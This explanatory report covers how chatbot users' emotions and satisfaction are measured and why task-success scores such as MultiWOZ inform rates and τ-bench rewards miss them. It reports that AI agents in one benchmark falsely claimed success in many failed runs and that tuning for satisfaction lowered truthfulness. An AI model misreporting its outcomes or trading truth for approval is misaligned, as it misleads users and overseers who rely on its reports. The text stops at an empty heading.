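# Measuring how a chatbot's responses affect users' emotional state, and why task success alone misses it

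## Emotion, frustration, satisfaction and task success

A task-oriented dialogue system is a chatbot or voice system that helps a person complete a specific task, such as booking a hotel, moving an appointment or finding a train. Developers have mostly judged these systems by task success, meaning whether the user's goal was met. A smaller line of research studies how the conversation affects the user's emotional state, which task success doesn't always reflect. A traveller may book the right room but leave annoyed because they had to type the dates four times. Another may learn that every hotel in town is full but leave fairly content because the system answered immediately and made a sensible suggestion for the next town.

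### The user goal

In research on task-oriented systems, a user goal consists of constraints (a cheap hotel north of the centre, two nights from Friday) and requests (the phone number, a booking reference). Each message from the user or the system is a turn, and the system keeps a running record of the goal from turn to turn. In *EmoWOZ*, which presents a large collection of task conversations with emotion labels, Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021) contrast task-oriented systems with chit-chat systems, which imitate open conversation. Developers typically train a task-oriented system by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a higher numerical reward. Feng and colleagues observe that researchers accept that the reward ought to track user satisfaction, yet it often comes from hand-written rules.

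General-purpose assistants built on large language models now do much of the same work as task-oriented systems. One person may use the same assistant to plan a trip, repair a spreadsheet and talk about a bad day, sometimes in a single sitting. These users also have goals, but nobody has specified them in advance. *OnGoal* (Coscia, 2025) tested a chat interface that tracks the user's goals across a long conversation and displays progress on each. Twenty people used either this interface or an ordinary chat window for a writing task, and those with the tracker spent less time and effort reaching their goals. Keeping track of a goal over many turns evidently takes effort, which a score for the finished text would not measure. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) argues that current task-oriented systems still put completion metrics ahead of the user's perspective. That priority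 is harder to defend when the goal is vague and the conversation has no clear end.

### What an emotion is about

Psychologists often describe an emotion by two numbers. Valence is how positive or negative it is, and arousal is how activated the person feels. In the circular map that James Russell proposed in 1980, happiness has positive valence and high arousal, while sadness has negative valence and low arousal. *The Confrustion Constellation* (Baker, Cloude and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on confusion and frustration in learning, places frustration at strongly negative valence and somewhat above medium arousal. Researchers who work with text often record only valence, as a sentiment score that is usually +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and -1 for negative.

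The map doesn't show what a feeling is about. A user who is anxious about a missed flight and a user who is annoyed because a chatbot keeps offering the wrong date may be at almost the same point on it, but they need quite different replies.

Appraisal theories fill this gap by treating an emotion as a person's evaluation of a situation against something the person cares about. Dialogue researchers have borrowed one such theory, usually called OCC, from Ortony, Clore and Collins's *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988; second edition 2022). In this model, people judge events against their goals, the actions of agents against their standards, and objects against their tastes. The second edition distinguishes 24 types of emotion, each defined by how the person interprets the situation. Fear, for instance, is negative feeling about a bad event that might happen, and shame is negative feeling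 about one's own blameworthy act. A good or bad feeling that is not about anything counts as affect, and becomes an emotion only when it is directed at something.

Emotion depends on how a person construes an event, so one event can produce opposite emotions. Ortony and colleagues give the example of a World Cup final, where both sets of supporters watch the same result but only the losing side's are devastated. The theory holds that if someone sees a situation in a certain way, the potential for a certain emotion exists, but it does not predict who will see it that way. Ortony and colleagues also caution that bodily and facial signs generally show only when an emotion is intense. Much irritation with a chatbot is presumably mild, so an observer may miss it.

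The model also applies to dialogue, such as a hotel booking. "No rooms left" is an event that is bad for the user's goal. Misreading the dates is an action by the system that the user may disapprove of. The hotel itself is an object that the user may like or not. Feng and colleagues drop objects as a separate cause, arguing that an object in a task conversation always comes up through the system's suggestion or the event behind the request. That leaves the system, the user and outside events as possible causes of the user's emotions.

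Since users come to such a conversation to get something done, most of their emotion concerns whether it is getting done. An outside event, such as the missed flight, may put them in a bad state beforehand, but the emotions they go on to express are more often reactions to the prospect of success or failure. The counts in *EmoWOZ* fit this pattern: about 70% of user turns were neutral, and about nine in ten of the rest were labeled either satisfied or dissatisfied with the system. That share probably overstates how much of users' emotion concerns the task, because the users were crowdworkers pursuing assigned goals, with few troubles of their own to bring, and the researchers had designed the labels around user goals.

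Even when annotators choose from a short list of causes, their choice can be a matter of opinion. For example, when the system reported that no attraction matched the request and the user reacted badly, some annotators blamed the situation, but others could fairly blame the system for not offering an alternative.

### Frustration and its neighbours

"Frustration" has two meanings in psychology, and they call for different measurements. In their 1939 theory, John Dollard and colleagues defined frustration as an event in which something blocks a person from a goal they expected to reach. Berkowitz (1989), in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, revised the theory by proposing that such events lead to aggressive inclinations to the degree that they arouse negative affect. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, interpret this as a shift in focus from the event to the feeling. Hernandez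 Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, a study of a commercial booking system, also treat frustration as a feeling. Citing Berkowitz, they define it as the emotional state that results when an obstacle keeps a need from being met.

The emotional sense of "frustration" suits research on chatbots, but aggression researchers still typically use the word to mean the event, as Breuer and Elson (2017) point out in *Frustration-Aggression Theory*. A log with three failed searches therefore records frustration in the older, 1939 sense, but it is only a clue to whether the user felt frustrated.

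The 1939 theory does offer a useful account of how strongly people react to frustration. According to *Chapter 9*, the anger chapter of a university textbook, Dollard and colleagues expected a stronger reaction when the blocked reward was larger, when the person got none of it instead of part, when the goal was already close, and when frustrations had piled up. A booking that fails at the payment step after two earlier misunderstandings meets most of these conditions, while one that fails at the opening question meets few, yet both get the same score on a yes-or-no measure of task success.

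Users can also feel frustrated when they succeed. Hertzum and Hornbæk asked 234 people to log every frustrating episode during an hour of their normal computer use. Participants lost between 11% and 20% of the hour to these episodes, and the median frustration rating was 7 on a nine-point scale. They were unable to resolve only 26% of the episodes, so much of the frustration came from problems they got past. The percentages do not carry over to chatbots, because the study covered computer use in general and participants decided for themselves what counted as frustrating. But it is very likely that people can also complete a task with a chatbot and still feel frustrated.

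Confusion is the state most closely related to frustration, and it can easily turn into frustration. Baker and colleagues attribute confusion to a mismatch between what people know and what they encounter, and frustration to being unable to get past an obstacle. For example, a user is confused when they can't work out which date format a chatbot requires, and frustrated when they have typed the correct format three times and still get an error.

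Researchers often have to work with something other than frustration itself. Dissatisfaction, in the appraisal sense, is disapproval of something the system did. Low satisfaction is a poor overall judgement of an exchange or a whole conversation. Drop-off means the user leaves before the task is done or does not return to the service. They tend to occur together, but each can occur alone, as with four imaginary customers of one hotel chatbot.

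Frustration, dissatisfaction, ratings and task success don't always match. A woman needs a room near the hospital where her mother is having surgery, but everything nearby is full. The chatbot tells her this in one turn and offers the nearest alternative. She is frustrated because she can't get what she needs, but she has no complaint about the chatbot, so she takes the room and gives five stars. Another customer asks for somewhere quiet and is offered a hotel above a nightclub. He is dissatisfied and calls the suggestion silly, but he isn't frustrated, because nothing has held him up. The next hotel suits him, and he rates the conversation well. A frequent traveller books without trouble and can't fault any of the messages, but gives two stars because a rival's app does the job in a third of the time. A fourth customer is content with the conversation but closes the window halfway through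 because her train has reached the station.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues note that frustrated users often end a conversation abruptly. However, they did not use hang-ups to label frustration, because a frustrated user may carry on and a user may hang up for unrelated reasons. They also consider it error-prone to infer frustration from satisfaction ratings.

### Level, change and effect

Suppose the traveller with the missed flight opens a chat to rebook. On a scale from -1 to +1, the traveller's emotional state is -0.8 at the start and -0.2 at the end. Neither the final level, which looks poor, nor the change of +0.6, which looks excellent, measures the system's effect.

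The effect is the difference between what the user felt and what the same user would have felt, at the same moment, if the system had behaved in some other way. Write Y(a) for the user's emotion at the end under behaviour a, and Y(b) for the emotion under behaviour b. The effect of a compared with b is then

Y(a) − Y(b).

Suppose behaviour a is a chatbot that apologises and b is the same chatbot with plain replies. If plain replies would have left the traveller at -0.3, the apologies contributed 0.1. The other 0.5 of the improvement came from whatever the two versions share, such as the new ticket and the passing of time. Compared with a human agent or a web form instead, the same conversation would have a different effect. Nobody can observe both Y(a) and Y(b) in one person at one moment, so researchers have to compare groups of users, preferably by assigning the behaviour at random.

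Some older findings suggest that users' mood after a session can be a poor measure of how the session affected them. Hertzum and Hornbæk summarise a study in which Bessière and colleagues tried to predict the frustration and mood of 144 computer users. Facts about the frustrating incident, such as the time lost and the importance of the task, accounted for 16% of the variation in frustration when the incident occurred, but only 0.4% of the variation in mood after the session. Users' general mood and outlook, including their mood beforehand, accounted for 15% of the variation in mood after the session, and their attitudes to computers and confidence with them accounted for 12%. If a company asks customers how they feel at the end of a chat, the answers might therefore reflect the customers' general mood and attitudes much more than the chatbot's effect on them.

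### How to read a detector's score

Much of the research tests programs that detect emotion automatically and reports the results using a few standard measures. For example, human annotators might judge that 20 out of 100 conversations contain frustration, while a detector flags 10 conversations and is right about 8 of them.

| Annotators' judgement | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated (20) | 8 | 12 |
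| Not frustrated (80) | 2 | 78 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 8 of 10, or 0.80. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 8 of 20, or 0.40. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53.

The same calculation for the conversations without frustration gives an F1 of 0.92, because that class is large and easy to classify. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.73, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Accuracy would be 86%, only six points above the 80% that a detector would reach by never flagging anything.

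Kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement. The annotators and the detector agree on 86 conversations. But the annotators call 20% frustrated and the detector flags 10%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.74 of the cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46.

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers mostly use it to check whether human annotators agree with one another, with a variant called Fleiss' kappa when there are more than two. Feng and colleagues report 0.60 for their emotion labels. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues report 0.48 for three in-house experts who worked from written guidelines and only had to decide whether a user was frustrated. So some of the cases where a detector differs from the labels will be ones on which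 the annotators also disagreed.

Feng and colleagues want high recall for dissatisfaction, because missing a failure may anger the user further and spoil the task. For the other emotions they lean towards precision, because congratulating a user who isn't excited makes the interaction slightly worse with no benefit.

### Who benefits

A working detector gives its owner some power over users. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues want one so that the system can repair a conversation that has gone wrong or pass the caller to a human. A less scrupulous company could use the same signal to time a sales offer for when a customer feels grateful, or to give refunds only to people who sound angry enough to leave.

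Harm can also occur without bad intentions. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) had language models serve simulated users, each with an assigned personality. The models completed about 90% of the tasks. When a model adapted its manner to the user's personality, satisfaction rose in side-by-side comparisons, but truthfulness fell. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have picked the less truthful version. Two of the models also mirrored the user's hostility when the user was explicitly labeled disagreeable. Because the users were simulated, how people would respond is unknown.

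## How task success is scored and what the score leaves out

Researchers usually score task success by checking whether what the system said satisfied a written user goal, or whether its actions left a database in the correct state. Both methods measure the outcome and leave out nearly everything in the conversation that led to it.

### Inform, success and the combined score

The best-known test against written goals uses MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 typed conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other needs of a visitor to Cambridge. Crowdworkers played both the visitor and the system, and most of the conversations in *EmoWOZ* come from this collection. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, describe the scoring, which runs roughly as follows:

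1. The script works on replies in which placeholders stand for specific values, so "The Ashby is on Mill Road" becomes "NAME is on ADDRESS".
2. Whenever a reply names a venue or a train, the script searches the database with the constraints the system has recorded so far. It treats one of the matches, picked at random, as the system's offer.
3. At the end, the script compares the last offer in each domain (hotel, train and so on) with the user's constraints. The inform rate is the share of conversations that pass in every domain.
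4. The script also checks that the system mentioned everything the user asked for, such as a phone number. The success rate is the share of conversations that pass both checks, so it can't exceed the inform rate.

Researchers then add BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences a reply shares with the reply a human wrote at that point. The combined score, which *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) still uses as its overall measure, is

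Combined = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU.

*Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an inform rate of 93.95, a success rate of 81.85 and a BLEU of 17.10 on conversations that span several domains. The first two average 87.90, and adding BLEU gives a total of 105.00, which isn't a percentage. One extra point of BLEU raises the total as much as one extra point of both inform and success, although Nekvinda and Dušek point out that BLEU suits dialogue badly, because a good reply can take many forms and the script contains only one of them.

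The usual set-up can't show how a system's replies affect users' emotions, because the system never talks to anyone. It writes a reply to a recorded conversation, and the next user message is the one a crowdworker originally wrote in answer to somebody else, even if the system's reply would have infuriated the user. Of the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek compared, seven had been evaluated only on inform, success and BLEU, and just two had been through human evaluation of whole conversations.

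Success rates also depend on which script computes them. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) ran two scripts on the same human-written conversations and got 67.9% from one and 82.3% from the other, because they handled trains differently.

*ESAinsTOD* (2026) beat the previous best system's combined score by 4.78 and 3.92 points on two versions of the benchmark. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (Saedi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the maximum possible inform and success rates on the easier conversations, which stay within one domain.

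### Comparing databases

Newer benchmarks let the system act. In τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in June 2024, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to return part of an order. The system under test talks to this customer, looks things up and changes records with software tools, and has to follow company policy throughout. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) gives the scoring rule for the original 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The conversation succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the system's messages contain all the information the task required, which the script looks for as exact strings of text:

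reward = 1 if (final database = target database) and (required information given), otherwise 0.

The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, came out in March 2026. It adds spoken conversations and a banking domain in which the system must find the right policy among 698 documents. Sierra scores the banking tasks by whether the system made the correct database updates, not by how polished the conversation sounds. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

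Older domains are easier. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a score of 79.5% on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on telephone and internet troubleshooting. In a benchmark from *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the system builds an on-screen form for the user instead of asking questions in chat, but success still means an exact match with the target database.

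### Two bookings with the same score

Suppose a woman wants a cheap hotel in the north of a town, with parking, for two nights from Friday, and she needs the booking reference. Only one hotel in the database, the Ashby, fits.

In the direct version of the conversation, she puts all of this in her first message. The system offers the Ashby, she accepts, and the system books it and gives her the reference.

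In the other version, she sends the same first message and the system offers the Bell, which has no parking. She repeats that she is driving. It offers the Crown, also without parking, and when she objects again it offers the Dale, where the nearest parking is a field. She asks for parking a fourth time. The system then offers the Ashby, she accepts, and it makes the same booking and gives her the reference.

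| | Direct | Parking ignored three times |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 1 | 1 |
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Final database matches target | Yes | Yes |
| Booking reference given | Yes | Yes |
| τ-bench reward | 1 | 1 |
| Turns | 4 | 10 |
| Times she asks for parking | 1 | 4 |
| Unsuitable offers | 0 | 3 |

The second conversation passes the inform check because the script evaluates only the last offer. It passes the database check because the three bad offers never changed a record. BLEU doesn't apply, since an invented conversation has no human-written reply to match. A chatbot whose conversations all went like the first would have the same 100% success rate as one whose conversations all went like the second.

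The last three rows of the table show effort and repetition, which the score misses but a developer could easily count. Time is also easy to measure. Sierra observes that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy on its banking tasks, and it expects users to find the slower ones less trustworthy. Tone is harder to measure, and the score doesn't include it, so the second system could have opened every reply with "As I already explained" and kept its perfect score.

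Task success also leaves out needs that nobody wrote into the goal. A woman booking a room may have a bad knee and want to be on the ground floor, but she doesn't think to mention it and the target database doesn't contain it. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers evaluate these systems, adds that users' goals can change in response to what the system does, and that an expert may consider a task resolved with less detail than a novice would want. It also includes two six-turn conversations that both resolve the task, but the user's sentiment score rises by 0.7 in one and hardly changes in the other.

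Finally, the woman might give up after the Crown and book by phone. That conversation would score 0, which is fair, but so would one in which the system politely booked the wrong weekend. The company can't tell from the score that one customer left angry while the other is still happy, having not yet noticed the mistake.

### What people make of the scored conversations

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with 451 people. Each played the customer in one of the 165 original tasks, talked with a system running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. If both figures use the same cut-off, people were about as likely to call a conversation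 successful when the benchmark failed it as when the benchmark passed it. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

When the participants and the benchmark disagree, either could be wrong. The rule requires one exact final state, so it fails a system that found another acceptable solution, and this version of τ-bench has known errors in its answer keys. But a customer can also be mistaken about whether a refund went through. And since the participants were acting, with no flight to catch and no money at stake, success may have mattered less to them than it would to real customers. Zhou and colleagues make a good case that the reward is a poor measure of how people judge a conversation, but their figures can't show how often each side was wrong.

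The study also suggests why a benchmark with simulated customers would rarely include a customer who gives up. The simulated customers were more polite than people, volunteered more information at once and used less accusatory language. The same system succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of conversations with simulated customers.

*ToolTurns* (2026) compares task success with a five-part rubric for dialogue quality. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Two definitions of task success correlated at 0.97, so an overly strict definition of success doesn't explain the low figure. The small model GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on the rubric than Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus completed 13.3 percentage points more of the tasks. A high rubric score doesn't show that users enjoyed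 the conversation.

### PersonaCUABench

The most detailed recent comparison of completion and satisfaction is *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It tests computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as finding a flight or sending an email. Each of the 74 tasks came in five versions, one in the original wording and one from each of four personas: a domain expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. Each persona put the request in its own words, answered the agent's questions, and rated the delivered result from 1 to 5.

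None of these users were real. One language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all of them, including the one who rated the original requests without any profile. The averages over nine agent models were:

| Who asked | Share of requirements met | Satisfaction at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Experts | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical users | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 3.42 |
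| Older adults | 0.402 | 3.10 |

At this level the two measures correlate fairly well, but in individual runs they diverge in both directions. Of the 646 persona runs in which the agent met every requirement, only 62.7% got the top rating and 25.9% got 3 or less. Of the fully successful original requests, 84.1% got the top rating and 9.5% got 3 or less. One possible reason is that the personas added wishes that weren't in the original tasks. Another is that simulated users with detailed profiles may judge more harshly than those without. The study design can't separate these two explanations.

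Partial scores could also hide dissatisfaction. In one case, a user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. It met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five.

Simulated users also often thought that a failed task was done. This happened in 56% of 800 failed runs on tasks that required an action on a website. The share fell to 27% when the users saw what had changed on the site.

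Some runs scored lower because the agent did as it was told. The persona had asked for a draft, or wanted to check an order before it went out, and the agent correctly stopped there. The checker required a finished action, so it recorded a failure. These requested stops made up 11.2% of all runs that scored below the original request for the same task and model. In such cases, the user's opinion at delivery is arguably the better measure.

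Li and colleagues compared the agents' closing messages with what had happened in the runs that lost points. The messages misreported the outcome in 26% of action tasks and 45% of information tasks. Excluding requested stops, users rated the action runs with a false report 3.47 on average, against 3.13 for those with an accurate one, and were more likely to believe that the task was done (55% against 41%). The runs weren't randomly assigned to accurate and false reports, so the difference may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if users reward good news they can't check.

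Two people rated 990 of the outputs on the same scale as the simulated users. Each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point in nearly 80% of cases. The precise averages therefore don't deserve much weight as estimates of human satisfaction. The findings on requested stops and false reports are safer because they don't depend on how closely simulated ratings match human ones.

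### What goes with satisfaction besides completion

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, tried to find out which other qualities matter. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and had five crowdworkers annotate each as if the recommender were a system. The annotators rated individual replies for relevance and interestingness, and whole conversations for understanding, task completion, efficiency and "interest arousal" (trying to intrigue the user into accepting an unfamiliar suggestion). They also rated their overall impression from 1 to 5.

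Task completion correlated strongly with the overall impression, at 0.790 on a rank correlation. Interest arousal had the same value to three decimal places, understanding reached 0.759, and efficiency trailed at 0.595. Siro and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in overall impression each set of ratings could account for:

| Ratings used | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
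| Task completion | 68.6% |
| Relevance and task completion | 76.1% |
| The four aspects of user experience | 80.3% |
| All six | 84.4% |

Once the ratings for relevance and task completion are known, the four experience aspects (understanding, interest arousal, efficiency and interestingness) add only about eight percentage points. Some of that gain would appear even if the extra ratings were noise, because adding variables to a regression never worsens its fit to the data it was fitted on. The ratings also overlap heavily. An annotator who liked a conversation probably rated it higher on everything, which would raise all the correlations.

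The weak result for efficiency suggests that the ten-turn hotel booking need not leave its user unhappy. Siro and colleagues called a conversation efficient if a suitable suggestion came within three exchanges, but annotators rated 64% of the inefficient ones satisfactory. The annotators' comments suggest that a good film suggestion at the end made up for a slow start. Repetition annoyed some of them, and one called it "strange" that an otherwise helpful recommender kept repeating itself, but only 1.8% of comments were about repetition.

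Still, these annotators were reading other people's conversations, and reading that someone had to repeat a request four times is much less tiresome than typing it four times. Film chat is also a leisurely task in which a few extra turns may be part of the fun, whereas a customer who needs a parking space is unlikely to want the system to interest her in unfamiliar options.

### Why developers keep the score

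Task success remains the standard measure for good reasons. *Counsel* (2026), which collects data for testing automated judges, describes the τ-bench check as an objective, programmatic measure of whether the system fulfilled the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values it because the same final state always gets the same score, so any variation between repeated runs comes from the agent and the simulated user, not from inconsistent scoring.

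An "objective" score here is one that is repeatable, but it can still be wrong. Sierra's 2026 release fixed tasks with wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out some of the 50 airline tasks to get a more reliable estimate. People can at least find and fix these errors, but it is much harder to say what would count as correcting a customer's three-star rating.

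The check is also cheap compared with recruiting 451 people, but it now saves little compared with simulating opinions. Li and colleagues estimate that the persona agents and automated judges for 3,330 runs cost about $202, excluding the opening requests. Simulated ratings at that price still don't reliably match a person's.

The strongest argument for a database check is that an agent's wording can't change the result. An agent that apologises well but doesn't issue the refund scores 0. The false reports in *PersonaCUABench* apparently impressed the simulated users, but they could not raise the agent's score on action tasks. A developer who replaced task success with user satisfaction would reward those reports.

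Task success and user satisfaction tend to go together. Feng, Jiao and colleagues argue in *Schema-guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-oriented Dialogues* that satisfaction in these conversations largely depends on how well the system fulfilled the user's goals. Their program predicted satisfaction better than earlier ones by modelling that fulfilment directly. The persona ratings in *PersonaCUABench* also show a link between success and satisfaction. Given one successful and one failed action run, the ratings at delivery would identify the successful one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This rose to 76% once the users had seen the changes on the website. Success is therefore useful evidence about how users feel on average, but weak evidence about any particular user.

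### Do more capable systems close the gap?

Better models remove some causes of frustration. The leading score on Sierra's banking tasks doubled within the year, and customers have less reason to be angry when their bank resolves a disputed payment. A system that reliably remembers the parking would also make the second hotel conversation go like the first.

There is little evidence that greater capability closes the rest of the gap. In *PersonaCUABench*, every model met 28% to 45% fewer requirements when personas made the requests, and the proportion lost was only weakly correlated with how well the model handled the original requests (-0.14). On those original requests, average satisfaction was 4.01 for MiniMax M3, the oldest of the nine models, and 3.89 for Claude Opus 5.5, the newest. With personas, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 3.15 to 3.69 depending on the group, compared with 3.05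 to 3.09 for MiniMax M3. Li and colleagues also tried simple remedies on one model, GPT-6 Astra, but neither showing it the user's profile nor forcing it to ask a question first recovered the lost completion.

These results can't show whether expectations are rising, because the same simulated user, with the same expectations, rated all nine models. That would take real people rating successive systems over months or years. There is some reason to expect that they would become harder to please, since frustration in the 1939 sense depends on what a person expected. As systems improve and people come to rely on them, the same failure should frustrate them more. Research on training chatbots with emotional signals also finds that sentiment and success scale differently with model size, so a developer can't assume that improving one will improve the other equally.

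## Ratings by users and outside judges, and models that predict them

Asking users is the obvious way to learn what task success leaves out. Researchers have asked people about the service and about their feelings, both during and after conversations. They have also had outside judges rate recorded conversations and have built models that predict ratings from a system's logs. Many of the resulting scores use a 1-to-5 scale, but they are less interchangeable than the shared scale suggests.

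### What users report, and when

Users often rate a system in a short survey at the end. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) used an eight-question survey to test a telephone weather service. Users rated, for example, whether the system understood them, whether its pace was right and whether they would use it regularly. The scores added up to a total between 8 and 40.

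Everyone in a laboratory study fills in the questionnaire because it is part of the task, but on a live service only users who reach the end and are willing to answer questions do so. The survey therefore misses some of the users whose answers would be most useful, such as a caller who hangs up after the third misunderstanding. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes one attempt to reach real users, in which the organisers of a competition diverted evening calls about Pittsburgh's buses to the competing systems and collected callers' feedback at the end.

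A rating at the end also relies on memory, and how much the user has to remember matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) pooled 90 usability tests. When participants rated their satisfaction after each task, the standard usability measures correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.60. When they gave one satisfaction rating for the whole test, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.24. The whole-test rating may still reflect the product as a whole, but it is little help in finding the task that went badly.

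Asking users for ratings during a conversation relies less on memory but interrupts them. Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009), in *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, had 25 people talk to a restaurant guide and press a number key after every turn to rate the conversation so far. A hidden operator played the system's replies from a script, so everyone met the same misunderstandings at the same points. Their ratings still differed widely, and even the first ones ranged from 3 to 5. When the system misheard, most people lowered their rating, but a few raised theirs because they liked the help and the rephrased question that followed. Some of the disagreement came from how people used the scale. Task success accounted for 15% of the variation in the raw ratings, and for 24% after the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread.

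Few live services could copy this. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that callers would have to key in or speak each rating. That would lengthen a call that costs them money, when most only want a quick piece of information.

All these ratings concern the service, and a person can think well of the service while feeling bad. The woman who couldn't get a room near the hospital was frustrated and gave five stars. Psychologists measure emotion with separate questionnaires, such as the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which David Watson and colleagues published in 1988. It lists ten positive words, such as "interested", and ten negative ones, such as "irritable". People rate how far each word applies from 1 to 5, which gives a positive and a negative total, each between 10 and 50. They can rate their feelings at this moment,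 today or over the past few weeks, but answers about longer periods depend more on memory and temperament. The word list doesn't quite suit chatbot research because it contains neither "frustrated" nor "satisfied", and its positive words mostly describe feeling energetic. A user who finishes a chat calm and content may therefore score low on both totals.

The Self-Assessment Manikin, which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang described in 1994, uses rows of cartoon figures instead of words. The person picks one figure each for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they feel), which takes seconds. The dominance row is useful because being stuck with a machine is partly a loss of control. But the ratings don't show what the feeling is about.

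Researchers can give either questionnaire to recruited participants before and after a conversation and compare the scores. Participants who quit partway through have no second score, so the average change covers only those who stayed.

### Who presses the thumb

General-purpose assistants usually put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. Any user can rate a reply at any time, and the rating depends little on memory because the reply is still on the screen. But most replies are never rated, and the users who do rate them are unlikely to be typical.

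Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 conversations are frustrating. Frustrated users press thumbs-down 10% of the time, and the rest press thumbs-up 1% of the time. The company receives 10 thumbs down and 9 thumbs up, so 53% of its ratings are negative although only 10% of its conversations were frustrating. Now suppose that frustrated users mostly just leave, so that 1% of them press, while 5% of contented users do. The same 1,000 conversations bring in 1 thumb down and 45 up, and 2% of the ratings are negative. In general, if p is the share of frustrating conversations, r the rate at which frustrated users press and s the rate at which the others do,

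share of thumbs down = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × s).

Collecting more thumbs ratings doesn't help, because the rates r and s would still be unequal. Comparing this month with last month is safer, but only if neither rate has changed. A redesign that makes the button easier to find could change the rates and look like an improvement in the assistant. It is better to choose conversations at random, ask those users directly, and work hard to get answers from nearly all of them.

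A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is also ambiguous. A thumbs-down may mean that the reply was wrong, rude, too long, or correct but unwelcome. This ambiguity matters more when developers use such ratings for training.

### Peaks, endings and averages

A developer who has a score for every turn still has to combine the scores into one number for the conversation. The mean, which is the natural choice, may poorly reflect what the user remembers.

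In an experiment published in 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. A second trial repeated that minute and added 30 seconds in which the water warmed by one degree. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. This is the best-known example of the peak-end rule, which holds that people's memory of an episode depends heavily on its most intense moment and its last moments, and very little on how long it lasted. A rough version of the rule predicts how people will remember an episode by averaging the peak and the end.

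Two conversations with the same five sentiment scores in opposite order show the difference:

| | Scores by turn | Mean | Peak | End | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | −0.8, −0.4, 0, +0.2, +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| Deteriorates | +0.5, +0.2, 0, −0.4, −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The two users' conversations have the same mean, but the peak-end rule predicts that the second user will remember hers as far worse. The mean is also easy to inflate. Adding five pleasant but useless turns at +0.2 each to the start of the second conversation would raise its mean to +0.05 without changing its peak or end.

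The rule comes from studies of experiences like pain, and it may not apply as well to booking a hotel. The turn-by-turn ratings that Engelbrecht and colleagues collected partly fit it, since users were fairly forgiving and raised their ratings again after they had got past a problem. But those users were rating the conversation so far, so the study didn't test what they remembered afterwards. Memory also isn't always what matters. Someone who wants to know how unpleasant a service is to use has good reason to count every turn, while a company that wants to know whether the customer will come back should probably care more about the ending.

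### Interaction Quality

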